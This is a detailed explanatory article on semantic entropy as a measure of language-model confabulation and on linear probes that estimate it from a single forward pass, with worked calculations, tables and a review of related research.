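# Estimating semantic entropy from a single forward pass with linear probes

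## What is semantic entropy, and what does it cost to measure?

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. If ten answers all say the same thing in different words, their semantic entropy is zero. It reaches its maximum for ten answers when they are all incompatible with each other. Researchers use the measure to flag questions on which a model is likely to make something up. Measuring it takes a lot of computation because the model has to generate several answers to each question instead of one. A semantic entropy probe needs less computation. It is a small linear classifier that tries to predict semantic entropy from the numbers a model computes internally while it processes the question or writes a single answer.

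### Hallucination and confabulation

"Hallucination" first meant generated text that is nonsensical or has no basis in the source material, but it now covers nearly every way a model can be wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., *Nature*, 2024) calls one kind confabulation: a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change it. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, even though its instructions are identical.

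Farquhar and colleagues left out errors that look like arbitrary ones to a reader but have other causes. A model may repeat a misconception from its training data, produce a falsehood because training rewarded it, or fail systematically at some kind of reasoning. They argue that these mechanisms are distinct and need different remedies. The narrower target is also more practical to measure. Arbitrary answers vary when the model is asked the same question repeatedly, so they can be detected without an answer key, whereas an error that the model repeats every time produces no variation to measure.

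### Why the probabilities of strings mislead

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run of the network over the text so far, and it produces a probability for every possible next token. After "The capital of France is", a forward pass might assign 0.9 to "Paris" and spread the remaining 0.1 over all other tokens. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A twenty-token answer therefore takes about twenty forward passes, run one after another. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one.

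An obvious way to measure a model's uncertainty is to take the entropy over its possible answers. The probability of each answer is the product of its token probabilities. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each outcome, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads out.

Many strings share a meaning, so entropy over strings can overstate how uncertain a model is about the answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), the paper that introduced semantic entropy, gives an example. Suppose a model answers the question about France's capital with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "Rome" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy is 0.94 nats, and the probability is split between different cities. If "Rome" is replaced with "It's Paris", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, although 0.9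 of the probability is now on one city. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before taking the entropy gives 0.33.

### Sampling, clustering and counting

The procedure starts with sampling. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question at temperature 1, changing nothing but the random seed.

The next step is to cluster the answers using entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers count as the same only if each entails the other. One direction isn't enough, because "She was born on 4 May 1950" entails "She was born in 1950", but the second sentence carries less information. The comparison has to include the question, because "Paris" makes the same claim as the full sentence only when it is read as a reply to the question about France.

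Kuhn and colleagues judged entailment with DeBERTa-large, an existing language model of 1.5 billion parameters trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They checked it against 300 generations they had labelled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues preferred to prompt GPT-3.5, whose judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

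The grouping algorithm is greedy. It takes the answers one at a time, compares each with a single member of every existing cluster, and either adds it to the first cluster that matches or starts a new one. Comparing with only one member assumes that sameness of meaning is transitive. An imperfect entailment model's judgments may not be transitive, so the clusters can depend on the order of the answers.

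Some clustering mistakes are matters of judgement more than of accuracy. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The algorithm split these into two clusters and so reported uncertainty where a reader would see none. The opposite also happens. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the Oxford research group behind the method that accompanied the *Nature* article, describes a question about what encephalitis inflames. The system merged the answers "brain" and "central nervous system", even though the question depends on the difference between them. Clusters also don't capture degrees of similarity. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Kernel Language Entropy* that "apple" ends up as far from "granny smith" as from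 "house".

The last step is the entropy. For a question x and an answer s made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the definitions are:

p(s | x) = p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | t₁, x) × … × p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁, x)

p(C | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over all answers s in cluster C

SE(x) = −Σ p(C | x) ln p(C | x), summed over all clusters

Nobody can compute this exactly, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Farquhar and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each cluster and divide by the total over all clusters, so that the shares sum to 1. They also replace each answer's log-probability with its average per token, since long answers would otherwise have extremely small probabilities. They concede that this step has little theoretical justification. The 2023 estimator averaged −ln p(C | x) over the clusters with equal weight, while theirs weights each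 term by the cluster's probability, which gave much better results according to OATML.

A simpler version needs no token probabilities at all. Discrete semantic entropy takes a cluster's probability to be its share of the N samples. If cluster k holds nₖ answers, then:

SE(x) = −Σ (nₖ / N) ln (nₖ / N)

This works on any model that returns text, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well as the full version.

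Suppose, then, that someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times. Six answers amount to Canberra, three to Sydney and one to Melbourne. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the three terms of the sum are 0.306, 0.361 and 0.230, which makes 0.90 nats. Other splits of ten answers give these values:

| Split of ten answers | Number of meanings | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
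| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 / 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 8 / 1 / 1 | 3 | 0.64 |
| 5 / 5 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 6 / 3 / 1 | 3 | 0.90 |
| ten single answers | 10 | 2.30 |

Semantic entropy depends on both the number of meanings and how evenly the samples are split among them, so an even split between two meanings can score higher than a lopsided split among three. With ten samples, it cannot exceed ln 10, however many answers the model might give. Ten samples also tend to miss rare meanings, which makes the estimate too low on average, as McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*.

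The score measures the model's uncertainty about the question as a whole rather than the correctness of any one answer. In the Australian example, the model's most common answer is correct even though the score is 0.90 nats.

### How well it flags wrong answers

The usual measure of how well such a warning works is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 1.6 and three right ones score 0, 0.3 and 1.2, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so someone still has to choose the score above which an answer should be checked rather than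 trusted.

Farquhar and colleagues ran the main test in 2024 on three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral 7B Instruct, all of which are now old models. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and primary-school arithmetic. Some of these datasets come with passages, which they withheld because the models made too few mistakes to study when they could see them. For each question, they sampled one answer at a temperature of 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt, and GPT-4 graded it against the reference answer. They calculated the entropy from the ten further answers, sampled at temperature 1.

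Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings, which omits the clustering. P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether the most likely one is true, reached 0.698. Embedding regression, which trains a classifier on the model's internal state to predict whether the answer will be correct, reached 0.687 and did worse when the training and test questions came from different sets. The comparison with string entropy best isolates the effect of grouping answers by meaning, because the two methods differ in little else.

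The grading counted every kind of mistake, including those that semantic entropy cannot detect, so 0.790 understates how well it finds confabulations specifically. Farquhar and colleagues also infer that confabulations make up a large part of what these models got wrong, because embedding regression can in principle detect any kind of error and still scored lower than semantic entropy. That inference is weaker, since the classifier had only 400 training questions per set and may have scored lower because it had too little data.

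Semantic entropy also beats a simple count of distinct meanings, though sometimes not by much. In Kuhn and colleagues' 2023 experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy scored 0.83 on TriviaQA against 0.79 for the count, and 0.77 against 0.66 on CoQA.

Results on trivia are similar for newer models. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with 32 samples per question and found an average AUROC of 0.804 on TriviaQA. The average was only 0.663 on open-ended questions from MMLU, an exam benchmark that relies more on reasoning.

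The *Nature* article also tests semantic entropy on longer text. GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 little-known people, which were split with another prompt into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the average semantic entropy over the six questions. The discrete version ranked false claims above true ones better than P(True) did, and better than simply asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. But the method needs 18 extra answers per claim, and with about seven claims per biography, that comes to nearly 130 short answers to check roughly a paragraph of text.

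### The cost of sampling

Measuring semantic entropy takes less computation for ordinary questions. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that it still takes 5 to 10 times as much as a plain answer, because the method typically needs 5 to 10 generations. OATML gives a similar figure of around tenfold, including the comparisons.

In the worst case, the number of those comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. Ten answers that all differ in meaning form 45 pairs, and checking both directions takes 90 runs of the entailment model, close to the N² that papers usually quote. Ten answers that all agree need only nine pairs, because each new answer is compared with a single cluster. Real questions are closer to the second case. Kuhn and colleagues found fewer than four distinct meanings per ten answers on average, even on the trivia questions that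 the model got wrong. They also say that DeBERTa compares a pair in less time than their main model needs to generate one token. Prompting a large general-purpose model to judge entailment takes more compute.

Generating the samples takes most of the time. In *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026) timed three methods that each draw ten samples, using Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA. One plain answer took 0.86 seconds and ten samples took 4.21 seconds. Processing the samples added 0.68 to 1.26 seconds, so each method took 5.7 to 6.4 times as long as one plain answer. Their own method groups answers by the similarity of sentence embeddings, without an entailment model, so the timings are a better guide to sampling time than to clustering time.

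A better estimator can reduce the number of samples needed. The Bayesian estimator in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) matches the AUROC of the standard one with 59% of the samples, or about six instead of ten. Generating six answers still takes several times as much compute as generating one.

Whether that much extra computation is acceptable depends on the use. Yarin Gal, the senior author of the *Nature* article, called it "a small price to pay" where reliability matters, in a University of Oxford announcement. Gal and his co-authors argue in the probe paper that the extra computation may confine semantic entropy to the most critical cases. Both views can be right, because a doctor with one question can wait five seconds, but an agent that chains hundreds of model calls would need the extra computation at every step. Phillips and colleagues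 give such agents as a reason to want a faster estimate.

### Hidden states and linear probes

A forward pass computes hidden states as well as next-token probabilities. Each layer of the network turns every input token into a list of numbers, which is that token's hidden state at that layer. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A question of eight tokens thus yields 256 hidden states, 32 for each token, before the model generates any of its answer.

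A linear probe is a classifier that takes one hidden state as input. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a sum z, and converts z into a probability with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). With a toy hidden state of three numbers (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and a constant of −0.5, z is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6 and the probability is 0.65. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit labelled examples, without changing the language model.

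The embedding regression in the *Nature* comparison was a probe of this kind, trained on labels for right and wrong answers. The labels can instead mark high and low semantic entropy. Creating these entropy labels requires sampling and clustering answers to the training questions, but a new question needs only the forward pass that the model runs anyway and a small calculation by the probe. For Llama-2-7B, that calculation takes 4,096 multiplications, while the forward pass takes roughly seven billion per token.

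## How does a linear probe estimate it from a single forward pass?

Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained semantic entropy probes on one or two thousand questions, each labelled as having high or low semantic entropy.

Exact semantic entropy depends only on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings, so it has a definite value before the first answer token appears. A single hidden state may not contain enough information about that value in a form that a weighted sum can extract. For short answers, though, the final layer's hidden state at the last prompt token must contain some, because it determines the probabilities of the first answer token. If those probabilities are split between "Canberra" and "Sydney", the sampled answers will differ in meaning. First-token probabilities are an imperfect guide, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" begin differently but mean the same thing.

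### The training procedure

Kossen and colleagues build the probe as follows:

1. For each training question, generate one answer greedily, which means taking the most likely token at every step. Store the hidden states at a chosen token position.
2. Sample ten more answers to the same question at temperature 1.
3. Group the ten answers by meaning with an entailment model, and compute discrete semantic entropy from the cluster shares.
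4. When every question has a score, choose a threshold and label each question 1 (high entropy) or 0 (low entropy).
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the stored hidden state.

At run time, the software runs the model as usual, reads the hidden state at the same position and layer, and passes it to the classifier.

None of these steps uses the correct answer. The training questions came from four question-answering datasets with answer keys (TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ Open), but only the accuracy probes and the tests of error detection needed the keys. A semantic entropy probe could be trained on any suitable set of unlabelled prompts. This is its main practical advantage over an accuracy probe, which needs training answers labelled as correct or incorrect.

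The sampling settings affect what the labels measure. Kossen and colleagues kept two common defaults that exclude unlikely tokens. At each step, the software considers only the 50 most likely tokens, and among those only the smallest set that holds 90% of the probability. The labels therefore describe a somewhat narrower distribution than the model's own at temperature 1, and rare meanings appear less often.

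The paper's formula for a cluster's share has a misprint. It divides by K, the number of clusters, instead of N, the number of samples. If ten answers split into clusters of 6, 3 and 1, the printed formula gives "probabilities" of 2, 1 and 0.33 instead of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

### From entropy scores to high and low labels

Kossen and colleagues divided semantic entropy into two classes for the probe to predict, although a linear regression could try to predict its numerical value directly. They chose classes partly because they ultimately wanted to flag answers as right or wrong, and partly to allow a like-for-like comparison with accuracy probes.

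Their threshold γ* is the value that leaves the two groups as tight as possible. For a candidate γ, put the scores below it in a low group and the rest in a high group, and take the mean of each. Then choose:

γ* = the γ that minimises Σ (SE(xⱼ) − mean of low group)² + Σ (SE(xⱼ) − mean of high group)²

The first sum runs over the questions in the low group and the second over those in the high group. The same kind of rule determines where a regression tree splits its data.

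Take six training questions with scores of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.61, 1.89 and 2.30 nats. The first two have ten matching answers each, and the third has one dissenting answer. A score of 1.61 comes from five meanings with two answers each, and 2.30 from ten answers that all differ. There are four places to cut:

| Low group | High group | Error in low group | Error in high group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
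| 0, 0 | 0.33, 1.61, 1.89, 2.30 | 0 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| 0, 0, 0.33 | 1.61, 1.89, 2.30 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0, 0, 0.33, 1.61 | 1.89, 2.30 | 1.76 | 0.08 | 1.84 |
| 0, 0, 0.33, 1.61, 1.89 | 2.30 | 3.34 | 0 | 3.34 |

The second cut wins easily. Its group means are 0.11 and 1.93, and any threshold between 0.33 and 1.61 produces the same labels.

The obvious alternative is an even split, with half the questions in each class. It gives identical labels on these six scores, but the two rules differ when the scores are lopsided. With scores of 0, 0.33, 0.50, 0.64, 1.89 and 2.30, an even split puts 0.64 in the high group, while the squared-error rule keeps it in the low group. Kossen and colleagues found their rule only slightly better than an even split in tests on Llama-2-70B. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, rebuilt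 the probe with an even split, cutting at the median.

Kossen and colleagues also tried soft labels. They passed each entropy through an S-shaped function centred on the threshold, so that an entropy just above the threshold became a label slightly over 0.5 instead of 1. Early results showed no improvement. For longer answers, they left some questions with mid-range entropy out of the training data.

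### Fitting the classifier and reading its output

The logistic regression here has an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. It minimises:

½ Σ wᵢ² + C Σ loss(xⱼ)

The loss for a question is −ln p if its label is high and −ln (1 − p) if its label is low, where p is the predicted probability of high entropy. A smaller C strengthens the penalty. Kossen and colleagues kept C = 1, the default in the scikit-learn software library. Phillips and colleagues used C = 0.1 after rescaling every input to the same spread, so the two settings aren't directly comparable.

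The penalty is there because the probe has more weights than training examples. Kossen and colleagues used 2,000 examples for short answers and 1,000 for long ones, while a single hidden state of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers. With that many weights, a linear classifier can nearly always fit its training labels perfectly, even random ones, so only its performance on unseen questions is informative.

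Having so little data is also a reason to keep the probe simple. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), a study of probes that predict correctness, found that plain linear probes on raw hidden states did well with limited training data, as long as the test questions resembled the training ones. The results could change substantially depending on how the prompt asked for answers and how the researchers graded them.

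The classifier outputs the probability that the question's semantic entropy is above the threshold. An output of 0.9 doesn't mean that the entropy is 0.9 nats or that the answer has a 90% chance of being wrong. Because the threshold comes from the training scores, what counts as "high" can differ between models and sets of questions.

The probability still provides a graded signal, as Kossen and colleagues point out, but it reflects confidence that the entropy is above the threshold, so a higher probability doesn't always mean a higher entropy. Suppose that questions with hidden states like A's always have an entropy of 1.61 nats, while questions with hidden states like B's have 2.30 in eight cases out of ten and 0.33 in the other two. With the threshold from the table, a well-fitted classifier gives A a probability near 1 and B a probability of 0.8, even though B's average entropy is higher,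 at 1.91 nats.

### Before the answer or after it

Kossen and colleagues trained separate probes for two token positions. One is the last prompt token, just before the model starts to answer. Their prompts end with "Answer:", so this is usually a colon. The colon itself contains no information about the question, but the hidden states at that position combine information from all the earlier tokens.

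Only this position gives an estimate from one forward pass without generating an answer. The same pass produces the probabilities for the first answer token, so the model can continue if the estimate is low. If it is high, the application can decline to answer, look up the information or hand the question to a person. Phillips and colleagues chose this position so that the application could do this before the model writes anything.

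The other position is the last answer token, which papers often call the "second last token" because an invisible end-of-sequence token follows it. Reading the hidden state there normally takes no extra forward pass. If an answer is twenty tokens long, the model processes the twentieth token on its twenty-first pass to generate the end-of-sequence token, and that pass also produces the hidden state. The estimate therefore requires almost no extra computation, but it is available only after the full answer has been written. If a length limit cuts the answer off, the software has to run one more pass to get the hidden state.

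The hidden state at the last answer token depends on which answer the model gave, while the one at the last prompt token does not. A probe that reads the last answer token can therefore give different estimates for "Melbourne" and "Canberra", even though semantic entropy is a property of the question and is the same in both cases. Kossen and colleagues trained their probes on greedy answers, so an application that samples its replies at a high temperature would give the probe a kind of hidden state that was absent from its training data.

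### Choosing the layers

Nothing in the method dictates which layer's hidden state to use. Kossen and colleagues trained a probe on each layer and compared them. For their summary results, they then picked the five adjacent layers with the highest average AUROC and joined the five hidden states end to end. For Llama-2-7B, that turns 4,096 inputs into 20,480. They made the same kind of selection for the accuracy probes:

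| Model and answer length | Layers in the model | Layers for the semantic entropy probe | Layers for the accuracy probe | Inputs to each probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, short | 32 | 28–32 | 18–22 | 20,480 |
| Mistral-7B, short | 32 | 28–32 | 12–16 | 20,480 |
| Phi-3-3.8B, short | 32 | 21–25 | 25–29 | 15,360 |
| Llama-2-70B, short | 80 | 76–80 | 75–79 | 40,960 |
| Llama-2-70B, long | 80 | 74–78 | 76–80 | 40,960 |
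| Llama-3-70B, long | 80 | 76–80 | 31–35 | 40,960 |

Probes predicted semantic entropy best from layers at or near the end of the network in every case except Phi-3. The best layers for predicting correctness were much less consistent. Someone building a probe for a new model can reasonably start with the late layers but should still test the others.

Choosing the best of 32 layers on the same questions used for the final score makes the result look slightly too good. Phillips and colleagues avoided this by choosing the layer through five-fold cross-validation within the training set. They divided the training questions into five parts, fitted the probe on four and checked it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been used for checking. Then they refitted the probe at the chosen layer on all the training questions and scored it on questions they hadn't used to choose the layer.

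Kossen and colleagues also probed other points inside each layer, which they call residual-stream and MLP outputs. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that forms one block of each layer. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B, probes on the hidden states consistently did better than probes on either of these outputs.

### When the labelling pays for itself

The probe needs little compute at run time because its training labels were computed beforehand. We can easily calculate how many questions it must handle to save as much compute as the labels took, using the compute needed to generate one ordinary answer as the unit.

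Measuring semantic entropy by sampling takes ten extra generations per question. Labelling a training question takes eleven, one for the greedy answer and ten for the samples, so labelling 2,000 questions requires 22,000 generations. The probe saves ten generations each time it replaces sampling, so after 2,200 questions it has saved as many as the labelling used. Spread over 10,000 questions, the labelling adds 2.2 generations per question, and over 100,000 it adds 0.22.

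More generally, with M training questions and N samples each, the break-even point is M × (N + 1) / N. Taking more samples hardly changes it, because both labelling the training questions and computing semantic entropy at run time then take more compute. The same is true of entailment checks. A probe that reads the last prompt token breaks even at exactly M questions, because that token's hidden state is available before any answer is generated, so training doesn't require the greedy answer. As a rule of thumb, a probe saves compute overall once it has been used on more questions than it took to train.

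A probe must be used on more questions before it saves compute overall if the alternative uses less compute than the procedure that made the labels. Compared with the six-sample estimator of Ciosek and colleagues, a probe trained on ten-sample labels makes up for the compute used in labeling after about 3,700 questions.

These steps take little computation for a small model. Generating and processing the answers for 2,000 questions would take a little over three hours at the speeds Karimi and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B. Fitting the logistic regression doesn't require a GPU. Kossen and colleagues estimate that all the experiments in their paper, across several models and many variants, took about 300 GPU-hours.

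Labelling takes more compute for larger models. Phillips and colleagues note in the self-distillation study that developers often generate many answers per prompt when they train models by reinforcement learning, so the samples may already exist. Their alternative, a small network that predicts a distribution over answer meanings, also needs the samples but does not need the entailment checks.

The calculation leaves out two other limitations. A probe's weights are fitted to one model's hidden states, so a new model needs new labels and a new break-even count. A probe also needs access to those hidden states, so a customer who sees only the model's text can't use one.

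The break-even point matters less when speed is more important than total computation, because the probe eliminates the wait for ten samples starting with the first question.

### An earlier version: "P(I know)"

Researchers were estimating a model's uncertainty from the end of the question before semantic entropy was introduced. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models at Anthropic to predict the probability that they could answer a question correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". They read this prediction from an extra output, or "value head", at the last token of the input.

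For each training question, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 and checked them against the answer key. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". Training on these copies pushes the predicted probability of "I know", called P(IK), towards 20/30, as a soft label of 0.67 would. On unseen TriviaQA questions, P(IK) from a 52-billion-parameter model separated the questions it mostly got right from those it mostly got wrong with an AUROC of 0.864.

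The score also depended on what was in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the score to 78%, although the training had included no such articles.

The semantic entropy probe reads the hidden state at the same position as P(IK) and also uses repeated sampling, but it doesn't need reference answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained the entire network together with the new output, so training could change the hidden states to make the prediction easier, whereas a linear probe can only use what the unmodified model already computes. The accuracy probes in later papers also keep the model frozen, but they are trained on correctness labels, as P(IK) is.

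The two targets, P(IK) and semantic entropy, can diverge sharply. Kadavath and colleagues credit AI researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that names numbers at random will be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75. Its semantic entropy would be close to the maximum, because nearly every sample names a different number.

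### Systems that reuse the recipe

Researchers have also used the same kind of labels for purposes other than flagging wrong answers. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) uses thresholded semantic entropy to test whether an agent's hidden states still carry the uncertainty just after it has read a web-search result. It places probes at an early, a middle and a late layer.

*KA2L* (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses semantic entropy labels to choose training questions. The system samples answers to an initial set of questions, labels each question "known" or "unknown" by its semantic entropy, and trains a classifier on the last token's hidden states. The classifier then sorts a much larger pool of questions, and the developers pay for correct answers only to those marked unknown. An occasional misclassification does little harm here because it wastes one training example rather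 than letting a false answer through.

The selection worked better than choosing questions at random. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 questions from NQ Open and scored its answers by their word overlap with the reference answers. Training on questions marked unknown gave a score of 44.96, compared with 38.53 for a random selection. On a set of medical questions, the scores were 29.96 and 26.67.

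Yin and colleagues' threshold rule resembles the one above, but as printed it minimises the squared difference between each entropy score and its own label of 0 or 1. A score above 0.5 is closer to 1 than to 0, so the best threshold is always near 0.5 nats, whatever the training scores. The threshold is therefore practically fixed under this formula, though Yin and colleagues call it dynamic. With ten answers, a 9/1 split (0.33 nats) counts as known and a 7/3 split (0.61 nats) counts as unknown. Moving the threshold by up to 0.2 nats in either direction lowered the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.885 to 0.854 at worst. Each move also changed the test labels, so these figures come from slightly different tasks.

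Yin and colleagues also replaced the linear classifier with an MLP whose intermediate layer is 14,336 units wide. Across nine models, they report AUROCs on TriviaQA that are 0.02 to 0.07 higher than a linear semantic entropy probe's. This gain is hard to interpret because the AUROCs being compared may not all measure the same thing. Sampled semantic entropy scores only 0.79 for Llama-3.1-8B, but it would score 1 by construction if the target were the high or low entropy label.

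A second system predicts a different quantity from the same samples. *Beyond Tokens* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts text and a large model checks it. The usual check goes token by token, so it can reject a draft that has the right meaning but different wording. *Beyond Tokens* checks whole reasoning steps by meaning. To do this, it trains a predictor for each model to estimate, from hidden states, how likely that model is to express the meaning of the drafted step.

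Each answer gets its own training label, nₖ / N, which is the share of sampled continuations that fall in its semantic cluster. If ten answers about Australia's capital split 6/3/1, a "Canberra" answer gets 0.6 and a "Melbourne" answer gets 0.1. The system accepts a drafted step with probability equal to the value from the large model's predictor divided by the value from the small model's, capped at 1. If those values are 0.3 and 0.6, the probability is one half.

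In Dong and colleagues' one-time setup, sampling 20 continuations per example and storing the hidden states took about eight hours for a 32-billion-parameter model and two hours for the small one. Clustering took roughly two more hours, and training the predictor took 20 minutes. At run time, the predictions added less than 0.4% to the total time. With them, two large models ran on average 2.7 and 2.1 times as fast as they did alone, but the share of problems they solved at the first attempt fell by an average of 4.9% and 3.9%.

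They also tested the effect of clustering errors by moving some of the samples to the wrong clusters before training. The system solved 89.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems with the original labels, 86.6% with 10% of the samples misplaced, and 71.7% with 30% misplaced. The last result was worse than the 77.5% it solved when random numbers replaced the predictions.

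## How closely does the probe's score follow semantic entropy?

For short answers to factual questions, a semantic entropy probe usually scores a question with high semantic entropy higher than one with low semantic entropy. Kossen and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95 for this task, depending on the model, the dataset and the layer. These figures measure only the probe's fidelity to semantic entropy and don't depend on whether the model's answers were correct.

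### Results for short answers

Kossen and colleagues tested Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters), Mistral-7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B on TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ Open. The answers averaged about 15 characters. The researchers labelled the test questions the same way as the training questions and checked how well the probe's score separated the two classes.

The AUROC at the last answer token generally rose from the early layers to the late ones. It was only slightly lower at the last prompt token. Most of the information the probe uses is therefore already in the hidden states before the model generates an answer, and one finished answer adds little.

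The AUROC range from 0.7 to 0.95 is wide. If the two classes' scores follow bell curves of equal width and the cut-off lies midway between them, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 misclassifies about 12% of questions. At 0.7 it misclassifies about 36%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Kossen and colleagues published these results as curves, without a table of values, and the range covers all four models together. The curves for the two sizes of Llama 2 have a similar shape, with the best results in the last five layers of each model. A small gap between these curves would mean little, because each model's labels come from its own samples and threshold, so the two probes have different tasks. The larger model also answered more questions correctly (75.7% against 64.8% on TriviaQA), which probably changes the mix of easy and borderline cases.

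Semantic entropy was easier to predict than correctness. For the same models and datasets, probes had a significantly higher AUROC for separating high from low entropy than accuracy probes had for separating right from wrong answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest this is because semantic entropy is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model and on imperfect grading. That is plausible, but superficial cues could produce the same gap. For instance, yes-or-no questions tend to have low entropy because they allow few answers, and a probe can recognise them from their wording.

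All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and good fidelity on them doesn't guarantee it for newer ones.

### What the AUROC leaves out

Sorting questions into two classes discards the differences within each class. Take six questions with entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.61, 1.89 and 2.30 nats, the last three labelled high. Suppose a probe scores them 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, because every high question scores above every low one, but the order within the high class is reversed. This doesn't matter if an application only needs a warning flag, but one that sends the few most uncertain questions to a human expert would send the wrong ones.

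Reporting a correlation with the original entropy values would also help, although it can hide the same problem. In this example, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0.88 because the gap between the two groups outweighs the reversed order inside them. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the questions, is 0.58.

*Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between semantic entropy probes and true semantic entropy, in a passage describing the probes of Kossen and colleagues. Their paper does not report any correlation coefficient, so it can't be cited as the source of this number.

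AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely the probe's probabilities match the actual frequency of high-entropy questions. A probe that gave 0.51 to every low-entropy question and 0.52 to every high-entropy one would have an AUROC of 1, though its outputs would be useless as probabilities. To test calibration, a developer could collect the questions with outputs near 0.8 and check whether about 80% of them have high entropy. Kossen and colleagues evaluated their probes by AUROC alone. Calibration is worth checking separately because the probes have more weights than training examples, and such classifiers are often overconfident on new data.

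A probe that predicted entropy in nats could also rank questions correctly but predict their entropies inaccurately. For example, if it predicted 3 and 5 nats for two questions whose entropies are 0 and 2, it would rank them perfectly but overestimate each by 3 nats. The usual measure of accuracy for numerical predictions is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average, and negative for worse ones.

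*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a linear probe to predict a different kind of uncertainty, the part of a model's prediction error that a better model could avoid. On the largest models of four families, the probe's R² was 0.10, −0.08, −1.35 and −1.59. A simple prediction from the model's own entropy had an R² between 0.10 and 0.27. A linear probe on hidden states can therefore do much worse than a constant at predicting a number, though these results don't carry over directly to semantic entropy.

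### How noisy the labels are

The AUROC compares the probe with an estimate of semantic entropy from ten samples, which can be far from the true value. Suppose that a model gives one meaning with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The true semantic entropy is 0.33 nats. The chance that ten samples all have the first meaning is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the estimate is then 0. The full range of outcomes looks like this:

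| Samples with the rarer meaning | Chance | Estimated semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.61 |
| 4 or more | 1% | about 0.67 |

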